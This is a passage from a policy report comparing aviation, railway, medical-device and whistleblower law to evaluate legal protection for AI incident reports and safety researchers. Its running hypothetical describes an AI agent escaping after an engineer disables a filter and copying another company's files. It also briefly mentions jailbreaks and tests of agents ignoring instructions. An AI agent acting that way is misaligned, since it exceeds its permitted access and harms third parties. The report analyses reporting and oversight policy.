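The first of the pilot's two protections is a limit on evidence. Under 14 CFR 91.25, a federal regulation, the FAA can't use her report "or information derived therefrom" in an enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a crime. This is derivative-use immunity, but only against the FAA. If an inspector somehow recognised her flight from the published version of her report and pulled that day's radar recordings to build a case, she could object to the recordings as well as the report.

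The regulation doesn't specify who would have to prove where the recordings came from. Prosecutors have lost convictions over that question in criminal cases, but NASA's procedure makes it matter less in aviation, because an inspector who doesn't know which flight a report describes can't use the report to find that flight's records.

The limit on evidence doesn't help the pilot if the FAA has another source. A controller may have watched on radar as her plane crossed the boundary. According to the aviation magazine Air Facts Journal, the FAA usually has other information that leads it to investigate.

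The pilot's other protection is a waiver of punishment, which applies even when the FAA's evidence owes nothing to her report. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA hasn't found her responsible for another violation in the previous five years;
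- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is her proof.

The waiver resembles transactional immunity, because the source of the evidence doesn't matter. But the finding remains, and it would disqualify her from another waiver for five years. The waiver also has a weaker legal basis than the limit on evidence, because it appears in an advisory circular that doesn't have the force of law. The limit on evidence also has no deadline, and it covers deliberate violations as long as they aren't criminal.

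If a legislature copied only the limit on evidence, an AI developer could still face a penalty whenever a victim had complained independently. If it copied only the waiver, the developer would escape a fine, but a regulator could use the developer's own report to find a violation. An injured company might then cite that finding in a lawsuit, because neither aviation rule restricts private plaintiffs.

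### Airline programmes and sole-source reports

Airline employees can also report through an Aviation Safety Action Program, which their employer sets up by agreement with the FAA. The FAA does see these reports. A committee made up of one member from the airline, one from the FAA and usually one representing the employees decides whether to accept each report. If the members can't agree about a report of an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides.

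Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), an employee's protection depends on what they did. If the program's committee accepts their report, the FAA takes no action against them, provided they complete any retraining or other correction the committee requires. This appears to hold even if the FAA had already opened an enforcement investigation, because responsibility for that investigation passes to the FAA's member on the committee.

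The committee normally excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations. The FAA's member can then give an enforcement office the date, the flight number, the apparent violation and similar details. The office may use these to begin what the FAA calls an "independent investigation", but it generally can't take anything else from the report or the committee. Under *Kastigar*, evidence found this way would be tainted, because the report prompted the search.

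A regulator that found a developer's logs by following up the developer's report could cite the FAA's usage to argue that it had obtained them "independently" under H.R. 9477. The FAA defined the phrase only for its own programme, so a court wouldn't have to accept that argument.

Employees get no protection for reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. The FAA can use the whole report as evidence, along with any interviews the committee conducted.

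A report is "sole-source" if all the FAA's evidence of the event came from the report. A controller's report or a call to a hotline would make the report "non-sole-source". The committee disregards lateness if a report is sole-source, but it can count a delay against a pilot if the FAA already had evidence from a controller.

H.R. 9477, by contrast, would let the government use a late report to penalise the delay. The FAA's approach makes more sense if the main aim is to learn about incidents that nobody else noticed.

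A report can still provide leads about other people. If a pilot mentions a mechanic's mistake, the committee may invite the mechanic to file a report too. If the mechanic doesn't file one in time, the committee refers the possible violation for investigation.

### Flight data

The FAA's rule on flight data, 14 CFR 13.401, protects records that machines create, so it is more relevant to a developer's network logs. Airlines in approved programmes analyse digital data from ordinary flights. They might find that their planes descend too quickly towards a particular airport. They give the FAA summary statistics and keep the data from individual flights.

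The FAA can't use the data or the statistics in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In 2000 it proposed a weaker rule that would have barred punitive action but allowed "remedial" action. Airlines and pilots' associations objected. They had warned that they would leave the voluntary programmes if they weren't adequately protected, and Congress had told the FAA to propose a rule protecting them. The FAA dropped the distinction between punitive and remedial action.

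The final rule doesn't mention derived information. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) explains that the agency could still bring cases based on other sources, including its own inspections. The agency fully expected to send inspectors to areas where the statistics suggested a problem. If the data showed steep descents at an airport, for example, the FAA could put an inspector on a flight there and act on any violation the inspector saw.

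Suppose an AI law worked the same way, and developers gave a regulator monthly figures on how often their staff disabled safety filters. If a high figure led the regulator to inspect a developer, and it found the engineer's message from the running example, it could use the message against the developer but not the figures.

To keep this protection, an airline needs an approved plan for correcting the problems its data reveals. If the airline doesn't correct them, the FAA can withdraw its approval, and any data the airline collects after that is unprotected. This gives the FAA some influence over what the airline does next, which a safe harbour for a single report would not.

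### "Only because" in European law

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) covers both compulsory and voluntary aviation reports. Under Article 16(6), member states must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations they learn of "only because" someone reported them under the regulation. The rule doesn't override national criminal law, and it doesn't protect wilful misconduct or a serious and manifest disregard of an obvious risk.

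An earlier EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), had a similar rule, with an exception for gross negligence. Britain kept the 2014 rule after it left the EU. Under the British version, *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, the aviation authority can still take any action needed to maintain or improve safety. It could presumably make a pilot retrain even when it couldn't punish her.

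If the pilot's report is the authority's only source, Article 16(6) protects her more than derivative-use immunity would, because the authority can't bring a case at all and nobody has to trace where its evidence came from. But if a controller has already reported the same flight, the authority can bring a case, and the pilot has to rely on Article 16(7). That paragraph prevents authorities from using information in her report against her in administrative or disciplinary proceedings, but it doesn't mention evidence they find by following up the report.

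The outcome is less clear if the second source appears later. Suppose the pilot reports on Monday and the controller on Friday. The violation came to the authority's attention only because of the pilot's report, so on a literal reading the authority can never bring a case. The authority could reply that it had another source by the time it started proceedings.

An AI law with this wording would raise the same question whenever a victim discovered an intrusion after the developer had reported it. Under the literal reading, a developer would benefit from reporting before the victim noticed, which seems desirable. But strong evidence from the victim's own servers couldn't revive the case. The word "solely" in CIRCIA also makes protection depend on whether there was another source, but CIRCIA limits how regulators use information, whereas the EU rule stops the proceedings themselves.

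### Railways and medical devices

American railways must report accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. Under the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, "no part" of such a report may be used in a lawsuit for damages over something the report mentions. The statute restricts people who sue the railway but doesn't stop the regulator from using the report. The FAA's rule on NASA reports instead restricts the regulator and doesn't stop people who sue from using the reports.

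Suppose a train hits a car at a crossing and the railway reports that the warning signal failed. The injured driver can't show the jury that report, but she can still prove the failure by questioning the employee who inspected the signal and obtaining its maintenance log.

The Federal Railroad Administration's regulation is worded more broadly and bars using the monthly reports "for any purpose" in a damages case. A railway might argue that this stops the driver from using the report to decide which log to request. However, the public can examine these reports, so a court would struggle to stop a plaintiff's lawyer from reading one and asking for the right log.

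Section 360i of title 21 of the U.S. Code protects medical device reports made by hospitals, their staff and certain physicians. Private parties can't use these reports in a civil case unless whoever made the report knew the information was false. If a hospital reports that an infusion pump gave a patient an overdose, the patient can't use the report, but can still have an expert examine the pump and its internal records.

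This statutory bar doesn't cover reports from the device's manufacturer, whose position is closer to an AI developer's. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation helps manufacturers a little by providing that a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. A plaintiff may still try to use the report to show what the manufacturer knew, and when.

The table assumes that the reporter has met any conditions for protection.

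| Rule | Whom does it restrict? | Can they use evidence found through the report or data? | What if they have another source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NASA | The FAA | No | The FAA can find a violation, but waives the punishment if it was inadvertent |
| Airline programme, accepted report | The FAA | No, because it takes no action | It apparently still takes no action |
| Airline programme, report excluded as reckless | The FAA | Yes | It can use that too |
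| Flight data | The FAA | Yes, at least if inspectors find it | It can use that too |
| EU aviation reports | National authorities | No, if the report was their only source | They can bring a case, but not use the report's information in administrative or disciplinary proceedings |
| Railway accident reports | Parties to damages suits | Generally yes | They can use that too |
| Hospital reports on medical devices | Private parties in civil suits | Generally yes | They can use that too |

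### How well does the aviation model fit AI?

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national hub for voluntary AI incident reports, partly modelled on NASA's system. It suggests that NIST run the hub because NIST, like NASA, works closely with industry without regulating it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine safety-critical industries in the United States. It calls NASA's system the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator, but questions whether such a system would suit AI.

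The separate recipient is probably the easiest feature to copy, and the October federal practices already call for developers to report to NIST. But NASA earns reporters' trust partly by withholding their identities from the FAA. Under the proposal from Croxton and colleagues, developers would report to a neutral hub, but the hub's staff might share incidents with enforcers at the Justice Department and the FTC, while taking unspecified steps to limit retribution. Under H.R. 9477, the Secretary of Commerce would both receive reports and impose penalties for breaking the reporting rules.

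Removing names from reports would work less well for AI than for aviation. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975, and any of thousands of pilots could have misread a chart, but only a few companies train frontier models. An official reading a report of the incident in the running example could often guess which developer had sent it, and a victim that had noticed the intrusion might know immediately.

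An AI law would therefore have to rely much more on the words "or information derived therefrom". Regulators would often know whom a report described, so the law would also have to specify who must prove where the regulators' evidence came from.

The same phrase could also harm the public more in AI than in aviation. The FAA can often learn about a violation from controllers and radar, whether or not the pilot reports it. An AI regulator has nothing like radar for training runs, so a ban on derived evidence could block a much larger share of its cases.

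Aviation limits this drawback by excluding accidents from protection. The NTSB investigates accidents and can subpoena records and inspect wreckage without relying on anyone's voluntary report, but it cannot punish anyone. Federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of damages suits, though a court can admit its investigators' factual reports. H.R. 9477, by contrast, would let the same official subpoena records and impose penalties. An AI law that copied NASA's immunity without the exclusion for accidents would protect developers even after accidents, when pilots lose their protection.

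The reporters also differ. A pilot who writes to NASA mainly wants to keep her licence, but AI engineers don't need one. Under most AI laws, the reporter is a company that fears penalties and lawsuits. The flight-data rule is a closer comparison, because it protects the airline as well as its staff. The FAA also has a policy of not taking enforcement action against companies that detect, disclose and promptly fix their own violations. Neither the rule nor the policy protects a company from lawsuits. Wei and Heim say AI legislators need to settle this issue, and suggest clarifying in advance whether plaintiffs can obtain incident reports.

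Aviation's treatment of deliberate acts would also be awkward for AI. The engineer in the running example switched off the filter on purpose but didn't intend the agent to escape. In the airline programmes, an act is intentional if the person knew a rule prohibited it. If the developer's own policy prohibited disabling the filter, a similar test might exclude the engineer's report. An AI law would have to specify whether the act or its outcome must be inadvertent for a report to qualify.

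Copying the institutions doesn't guarantee that companies will join. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system for near misses, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railways took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim see further obstacles for AI. Developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. Unions help to run the airline programmes, but AI developers have almost none. AI can cause harm in many industries at once, whereas NASA's analysts deal with one. A regulator that works closely with developers could also come to favour them.

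The case for the aviation model is strongest for near misses. Wei and Heim cite healthcare research suggesting that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, and they find broad agreement that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished. They also argue that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because fear of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires. A government that wants both may need separate systems, as aviation has.

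Much would then depend on where legislators drew the line between the two. American aviation law generally defines an accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. If an AI law used a similar test, the case of the agent that copied another company's files would be treated as confidential because the agent injured nobody and damaged nothing, though that company would probably object.

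## Are employees and outside researchers who report protected in the same way?

Employees who report an AI incident have some legal protection against their employer. Outside researchers rely mostly on promises that companies and prosecutors made voluntarily and can withdraw. H.R. 9477 would limit how others can use a report against the developer that filed it, but neither employees nor outside researchers get that protection.

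Employees and developers also have different interests in derivative evidence. A developer that reports an incident would like the regulator to look no further than the report, but an employee usually wants the regulator to ask for the logs, which may be the only proof that the employee is right. Employees are more afraid of losing their jobs, being sued over documents they took, and sometimes exposing their own part in the incident.

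These interests can conflict. Suppose a colleague of the engineer in the running example tells the regulator about the disabled filter on Monday, and the developer files its own report on Wednesday. Under H.R. 9477, the colleague's account would be information "obtained independently of the report", so the regulator could use it, and the logs it led to, against the developer. If the colleague came forward only after reading the developer's report, the developer could argue that her account derived from its report. A legislature that gave developers derivative-use immunity would need to decide whether employees who come forward this way count as independent sources.

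### Which employees does SB 53 protect?

Any employee in California can report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency under the state's general whistleblower statute. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this now includes violations of SB 53, such as failing to report a critical safety incident or ignoring the safety framework that a large developer must publish.

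SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which SB 53 sets a high threshold. LawAI points out that it is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The definition might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. A California Assembly committee analysis records that legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, although developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

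In the running example, the colleague would struggle to show a catastrophic risk because the agent only copied some files. She would have a better case if the developer's published framework promised to filter outbound traffic. Disabling the filter might then have violated SB 53, and any employee could report that.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee can report a lawful but dangerous situation to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own reports.

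If the developer fires an employee who has reported, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". Disputes over the reason are common. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

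California can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, according to LawAI, so the employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat to a large developer. Large developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. An employee can use it if she reports in good faith, but to win a retaliation claim she needs "reasonable cause" for her belief. An employee who used the channel properly might therefore have no claim under SB 53 if someone revealed her name and her concern turned out to be poorly founded.

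### The federal whistleblower bills

The proposed federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would avoid California's high threshold. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with a bipartisan group in May 2025. It would protect reports of violations of federal law and of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee wouldn't have to estimate deaths, and a reasonable belief would be enough even if it turned out to be wrong.

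The words "failure to appropriately respond" could still leave the colleague unprotected. If the developer had restored the filter within minutes and warned the company whose files the agent copied, she might have no failure to report. She could also rely on the bill's separate protection for reporting security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology. The missing outbound filter might qualify, because someone could use the opening to copy the model itself, but the agent's theft of another company's files does not.

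The bill covers former employees and independent contractors. Grassley's original text already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department hadn't reached a final decision within 180 days. She could get her job back with double back pay, and the employer couldn't use an arbitration clause to keep her out of court.

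Congress hasn't passed the bill. Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers were still negotiating at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the final defence bill leaves out the amendment, the senators will probably have to start again in the new Congress in January.

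The Great American AI Act draft has a similar whistleblower section, but it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law and related rules. The U.S. House of Representatives text may still cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, because it cross-references the law that protects federal civil servants, which covers such dangers. It isn't clear how a court would apply a civil-service rule to someone at a private AI company. The whistleblower section has no end date, unlike the draft's incident-reporting duties, which would expire after three years.

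Obernolte and Trahan left whistleblower protection out of the FRONTIER Act but kept a confidential reporting channel open to the public. An employee could therefore tell the Commerce Department about an incident, but the bill wouldn't stop her employer from firing her for it. Obernolte also co-sponsors the separate whistleblower bill, which may explain the omission. In September he still hoped for a November committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined AI package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. The changes Lau and colleagues list include wider incident reporting but no whistleblower protection.

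The omission could also weaken state law. California protects employees who report violations of SB 53's transparency and reporting rules. If the FRONTIER Act displaced those rules, employees would have fewer violations of state law to report.

### Taking documents as proof

An employee may need documents to back up her account, and a developer may call many of them trade secrets. 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), enacted in 2016, protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects them when they include trade secrets in court documents filed under seal.

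This immunity bars civil and criminal liability for the disclosure itself, no matter what evidence is used to prove it. It doesn't cover a leak to a journalist. It also requires a suspected violation of law, whereas SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers that are lawful. A covered employee who reported such a danger to the attorney general would be protected against retaliation, but might not be immune from a trade-secret claim.

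Courts have had more difficulty with documents that an employee took but didn't disclose. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's cameras recorded a manager carrying boxes of documents out of its offices. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report unlawful practices. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim because the record didn't yet show what the documents contained, whether he had given the lawyer all of them, or whether he had used them for anything else. The judge also ordered him to give up the documents.

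Employees have done better when it was clear who received the documents. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a drug company's trade-secret claim against a former employee who had passed documents to her lawyer for a discrimination case. In *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021), a judge in Ohio dismissed trade-secret claims against a former Ernst & Young employee who had given an energy company's documents to his lawyer and the SEC.

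If an employee downloads 10,000 internal messages and sends 50 to the attorney general, Section 1833(b) should cover those 50. The developer could still sue her over the rest, particularly if she kept them at home in case they became useful.

Someone who reports could still face a claim for breaking a confidentiality agreement, because Section 1833(b) limits only trade-secret law. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee had copied almost eleven gigabytes of company data before bringing a fraud case on the government's behalf. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's contract claim because she had copied so much data indiscriminately. It left open whether public policy might excuse someone who took only what she reasonably needed. Section 1833(b) also states that it doesn't excuse unlawful access, so it wouldn't help an employee who used someone else's password.

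### How Europe treats the same documents

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive addresses taking documents more directly. Under Article 21, people who report a breach aren't liable for acquiring or accessing the information they report, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". According to the preamble, this immunity covers an employee who breaches her contract by copying documents or removing them from the building, as well as one who reads a co-worker's emails or opens files she doesn't normally use. Someone who hacks into a system or trespasses on the premises may still face prosecution under national law.

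The colleague could therefore copy the engineer's message from a shared system and give it to an authority without owing damages for taking it. Article 21 also covers her disclosure of trade secrets if she reasonably believed it was necessary to reveal the breach. But it protects her for acquiring information only if she reports it or lawfully makes it public, so she could be liable in Europe too for taking the other 9,950 messages.

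Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. An employee can report directly to the AI Office, which opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. For now, employees will mostly use it to report breaches of the rules on general-purpose models and prohibited practices, because the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Directive still doesn't cover reports of a serious danger that neither breaches an EU rule nor defeats a rule's purpose.

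The Directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when an authority fails to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect reports to officials and managers, so neither would have protected the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo for criticising OpenAI in public. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.

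However, the Directive works through national laws, mainly on employment, and may do little for an engineer in San Francisco. It requires authorities to keep a reporter's identity secret, along with anything from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce it. Authorities can still reveal this information if the law requires them to and disclosure is necessary and proportionate, for example to let an accused person prepare a defence.

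### The insider who helped cause the incident

If the engineer reports the incident himself and admits that he switched off the filter, none of these laws stops a prosecutor from quoting the admission or using it to find his message.

Section 1833(b) protects him only from trade-secret liability. SB 53 and the federal bills restrict employers. Grassley's bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting, but that doesn't make an earlier act lawful. In Europe, under Article 21, ordinary law still governs liability for acts that are unrelated to the report or unnecessary for revealing the breach. Switching off the filter caused the possible breach and wasn't a way of revealing it. The constitutional protection for compelled testimony wouldn't help him either, because he reported voluntarily.

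The SEC's whistleblower rules state that the programme doesn't give amnesty to people who provide information. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, told American authorities how the Swiss bank helped clients evade tax, but he still pleaded guilty in 2008 over his own part in the scheme and went to prison. The IRS later paid him $104 million for the information.

It is less clear whether the engineer is protected from losing his job. The developer can't fire him for reporting, but it may want to fire him for disabling the filter, which it might have learned about only from his report. Under SB 53, the answer depends on whether the developer had "independent reasons", but the law doesn't specify whether it must also have learned of those reasons independently.

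The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced a similar problem in *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016). A track foreman reported an injury at work. While investigating it, the railway heard that he had taken used railway ties without permission, and it fired him for theft. A jury found that the railway had retaliated against him for reporting the injury. Although the railway wouldn't have investigated without his report, the court reversed the verdict because the railway would have fired him for theft however it had found out. On that reasoning, a developer could use what it learned from the engineer's report to fire him if it could prove that it fires anyone who disables safety controls. California courts don't have to follow the decision, but SB 53's wording would allow them to adopt its reasoning.

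Grassley's bill protects insiders slightly more than the aviation whistleblower statute from which it takes its burden of proof. The aviation statute excludes employees who deliberately cause a safety violation without instructions from their employer. Grassley's bill omits that exclusion, so the engineer could bring a claim even though he helped cause the incident. He would still lose if the developer proved that it would have fired him anyway.

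H.R. 9477 would widen the gap in protection between the engineer and his employer, because its bar on evidence protects only the developer that filed the report. The engineer would be wise to see a lawyer before reporting anything. Section 1833(b) lets him show the lawyer confidential documents to report a suspected violation, and the lawyer can try to negotiate protection before the engineer tells prosecutors what he did.

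### Outside researchers

An outside researcher who tests a commercial AI model may break the company's rules before she finds anything to report. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, which left independent researchers open to account bans and lawsuits. The researchers also faced possible liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material.

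Whistleblower laws rarely help outside researchers. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives no protection to organisations that evaluate models. Grassley's bill would cover an individual tester whom a developer pays, but not an academic with an ordinary user account, who isn't a contractor. If the tester worked for an evaluation firm, the bill might stop the firm from punishing her, but it is less clear that it would stop the developer from ending the firm's contract.

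In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour for independent evaluation. Under the proposal behind it, companies would promise not to sue people who tested models in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly, and would not suspend their accounts for doing so. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to write a similar protection into a bill on research access to social media platforms, but the bill expired with the last Congress in January 2025. They also supported an exemption from section 1201 for AI safety research, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, partly because the researchers' main obstacles came from companies' terms and account controls.

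*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a more detailed system. Researchers would file standard flaw reports, developers would run disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a coordination centre would pass reports to every developer whose models might share the flaw. This would help when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. But one company's promise of legal protection wouldn't bind the others, so a researcher might lose protection when her report reached them.

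Researchers who test conventional computer security have more protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the anti-hacking law against people doing good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use what she learns primarily to make that kind of device or service safer. The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it.

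The policy may not cover AI safety research. A researcher who tricks a model into revealing another user's data has probably found a security flaw, but one who shows that it gives dangerous chemistry advice may have found only unsafe behaviour. The policy also gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, and the company can still sue a researcher under the same anti-hacking law if it meets that law's requirements for loss or damage. The Supreme Court reduced this risk somewhat in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) by reading part of the law narrowly, but it didn't fully settle when breaking a website's terms makes access unlawful.

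A company's promise not to sue researchers doesn't stop prosecutors from bringing charges. If the company also states that it authorises the research, prosecutors would have trouble proving that the researcher accessed its systems without authorisation. But the company writes the conditions and can usually change them for future research. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, but Klyman and colleagues report that several companies said they wouldn't change their practices until the government made them.

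An outside researcher's flaw report may include prompts that the company can match to her account, and the account's history may show other tests that broke the rules. A promise not to sue over qualifying research wouldn't necessarily stop the company from searching that history or acting on what it found. She may therefore need protection against derivative use more than an employee who only witnessed an incident does.

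Outside researchers face more legal risk when they test agents, because an agent may reach systems the developer doesn't own. Suppose a researcher is testing whether an agent will ignore its instructions, and it gets into another company's server. The developer may have authorised her test, but it can't authorise access to somebody else's computer. Prosecutors would have to prove that she intended the access, which would be difficult if she had taken sensible precautions. The other company could still sue her for negligence, and her careful report to the developer might be that company's best evidence.

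## Does wider immunity bring in more reports, and what does it cost?

A developer that cares only about money will report a hidden incident if it expects to lose less by reporting than by risking getting caught. Protecting the report alone often isn't enough, because an investigator can use it to find the logs. Protecting derivative evidence as well can make reporting the cheaper choice, but it takes evidence away from regulators and, if the rule covers private lawsuits, from victims.

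Experience in aviation and environmental law suggests that legal protection brings in more reports. But governments often changed several rules at once, and none of the studies discussed here separates the effect of protecting the report itself from the effect of protecting evidence found through it.

### The economics of confessing

Suppose a regulator inspects one company in ten and imposes a $1 million fine on any violator it finds. A violator that keeps quiet will pay $100,000 on average. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that the regulator can get violators to report themselves by lowering the fine for those that do to $100,000 or slightly less. In general, if p is the chance of getting caught and s is the fine, a company that reports itself should pay no more than p × s.

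This offer doesn't encourage violations, because a company deciding whether to break the rules expects to pay about as much as before. The regulator also saves money, since it doesn't need to inspect companies that have confessed. Companies that dislike risk benefit too, because they pay a small, certain amount instead of facing the chance of a large one.

The discount needed is 90% when violators have a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, and 20% when they have an eight-in-ten chance. Kaplow and Shavell therefore argue that someone who confesses before the police have much evidence should get a much larger reduction than someone who waits until they have plenty. For AI incidents, this would mean a larger reduction for a developer that reports before the victim has noticed anything.

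They think real discounts are often too small, and that people also stay silent for other reasons. Some underestimate the penalty or don't realise they broke a rule. Others know their violation is unusually hard to detect. For example, a developer might have checked that its agent left no trace on anyone else's server, so it would have little reason to accept a discount based on the average chance of detection.

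The biggest difference between Kaplow and Shavell's model and an AI incident is that the model's regulator can commit to a fixed amount that anyone who reports must pay. An AI developer can't get that commitment from every state attorney general and every company its agent might have harmed. Derivative-use immunity is a rough substitute because it limits how much a report raises the developer's chance of having to pay.

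### Evidence that exists because a company looked for it

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators generally know what they have done, but companies often don't know until they investigate, and investigating creates evidence. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the brewer Coors reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed its findings, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have discovered on its own.

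Their model shows why other companies might decide not to look. Suppose a hidden problem causes $10 million of harm and would cost $7 million to fix. The regulator has a 30% chance of discovering it if the company has investigated, because the investigation leaves documents behind, and a 15% chance if it hasn't. (The percentages come from an example in the article, and the dollar amounts are only illustrative.)

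The regulator wants a company that knows about the problem to fix it, so it sets the fine at $33.3 million. A company that has investigated then expects to pay 30% of that, or $10 million, so it would rather spend $7 million on the repair. A company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $5 million, so it is better off not knowing, even though the repair would prevent more harm than it costs.

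Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the fine should depend on how the regulator found the violation. In their example, regulators rely on a revealing document in 70% of the cases they bring against companies that investigated, but in only 20% of the cases against companies that didn't. The regulator could charge one and a third times the harm when it used such a document, and eight times the harm when it didn't. Both kinds of company would then expect to pay exactly the harm they caused, so neither would gain from ignorance. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with one and a third.)

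This is close to a graded version of derivative-use immunity. Full immunity would cut the lower fine to zero and leave the higher one unchanged, which would make violations cheaper overall. Pfaff and Sanchirico avoid that by raising the penalty for companies that the regulator catches without using their own documents. However, for a billion-dollar AI disaster, the higher fine would be $8 billion, which many developers couldn't pay. The regulator would also have to establish how it found each violation, much as prosecutors do at a *Kastigar* hearing.

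They also propose an extra fine for any harm the company would have fixed if it had looked. A developer can restore an outbound filter in minutes, so it would pay the extra fine for never having checked whether the filter was on. This would discourage deliberate ignorance without giving anyone immunity, but the regulator would need to know roughly what each repair costs.

### A worked illustration

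The numbers in this example are invented. An incident would cost a developer L = $100 million in penalties and damages if someone held it liable. The chance of that is p if the developer stays silent and q if it reports, and preparing the report costs r = $1 million. The developer reports only if

r + qL < pL

If the developer has a 10% chance of getting caught (p = 0.10), silence costs it $10 million on average. The last column of the table gives the penalty for silence that would make reporting cheaper at the same 10% chance.

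| What the law protects | Chance of liability after reporting (q) | Expected cost of reporting | Penalty needed for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the report | 0.35 | $36 million | More than $260 million |
| The report and leads from it, with no advantage over silence | 0.10 | $11 million | More than $10 million |
| The report and leads from it, with a slight advantage over silence | 0.08 | $9 million | None |
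| The event itself | 0 | $1 million | None |

If the law protects only the document, reporting costs $26 million more than silence. Because the developer has a one-in-ten chance of paying a penalty for silence, the penalty would have to be $260 million to make up the difference. California's maximum of $1 million would add $100,000 to the expected cost of silence. Under H.R. 9477, a developer would have to be 130 days late before the maximum penalty reached $260 million. An EU fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed $260 million for any company with revenue above about $8.7 billion.

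Reporting can leave a developer safer than staying silent, as it does when q is 0.08, if regulators struggle to prove an independent source for evidence they would have found anyway. Critics would reasonably call that a windfall, but a legislature doesn't have to provide it. If the immunity only puts the developer back where it would have been without the report, a penalty slightly above $10 million is enough to make it report.

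Derivative protection also matters less when an incident is hard to hide. Suppose the victim kept good logs, so the developer has a 60% chance of being held liable if it stays silent and a 65% chance if it files a report and the law protects only the report itself. Reporting then has an expected cost of $66 million, compared with $60 million for silence. A penalty for not reporting of just above $10 million would also make reporting the less expensive choice here, even if the law didn't protect evidence derived from the report. A government that got better at detecting incidents could therefore offer developers less protection.

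### Denmark's change to aviation reporting

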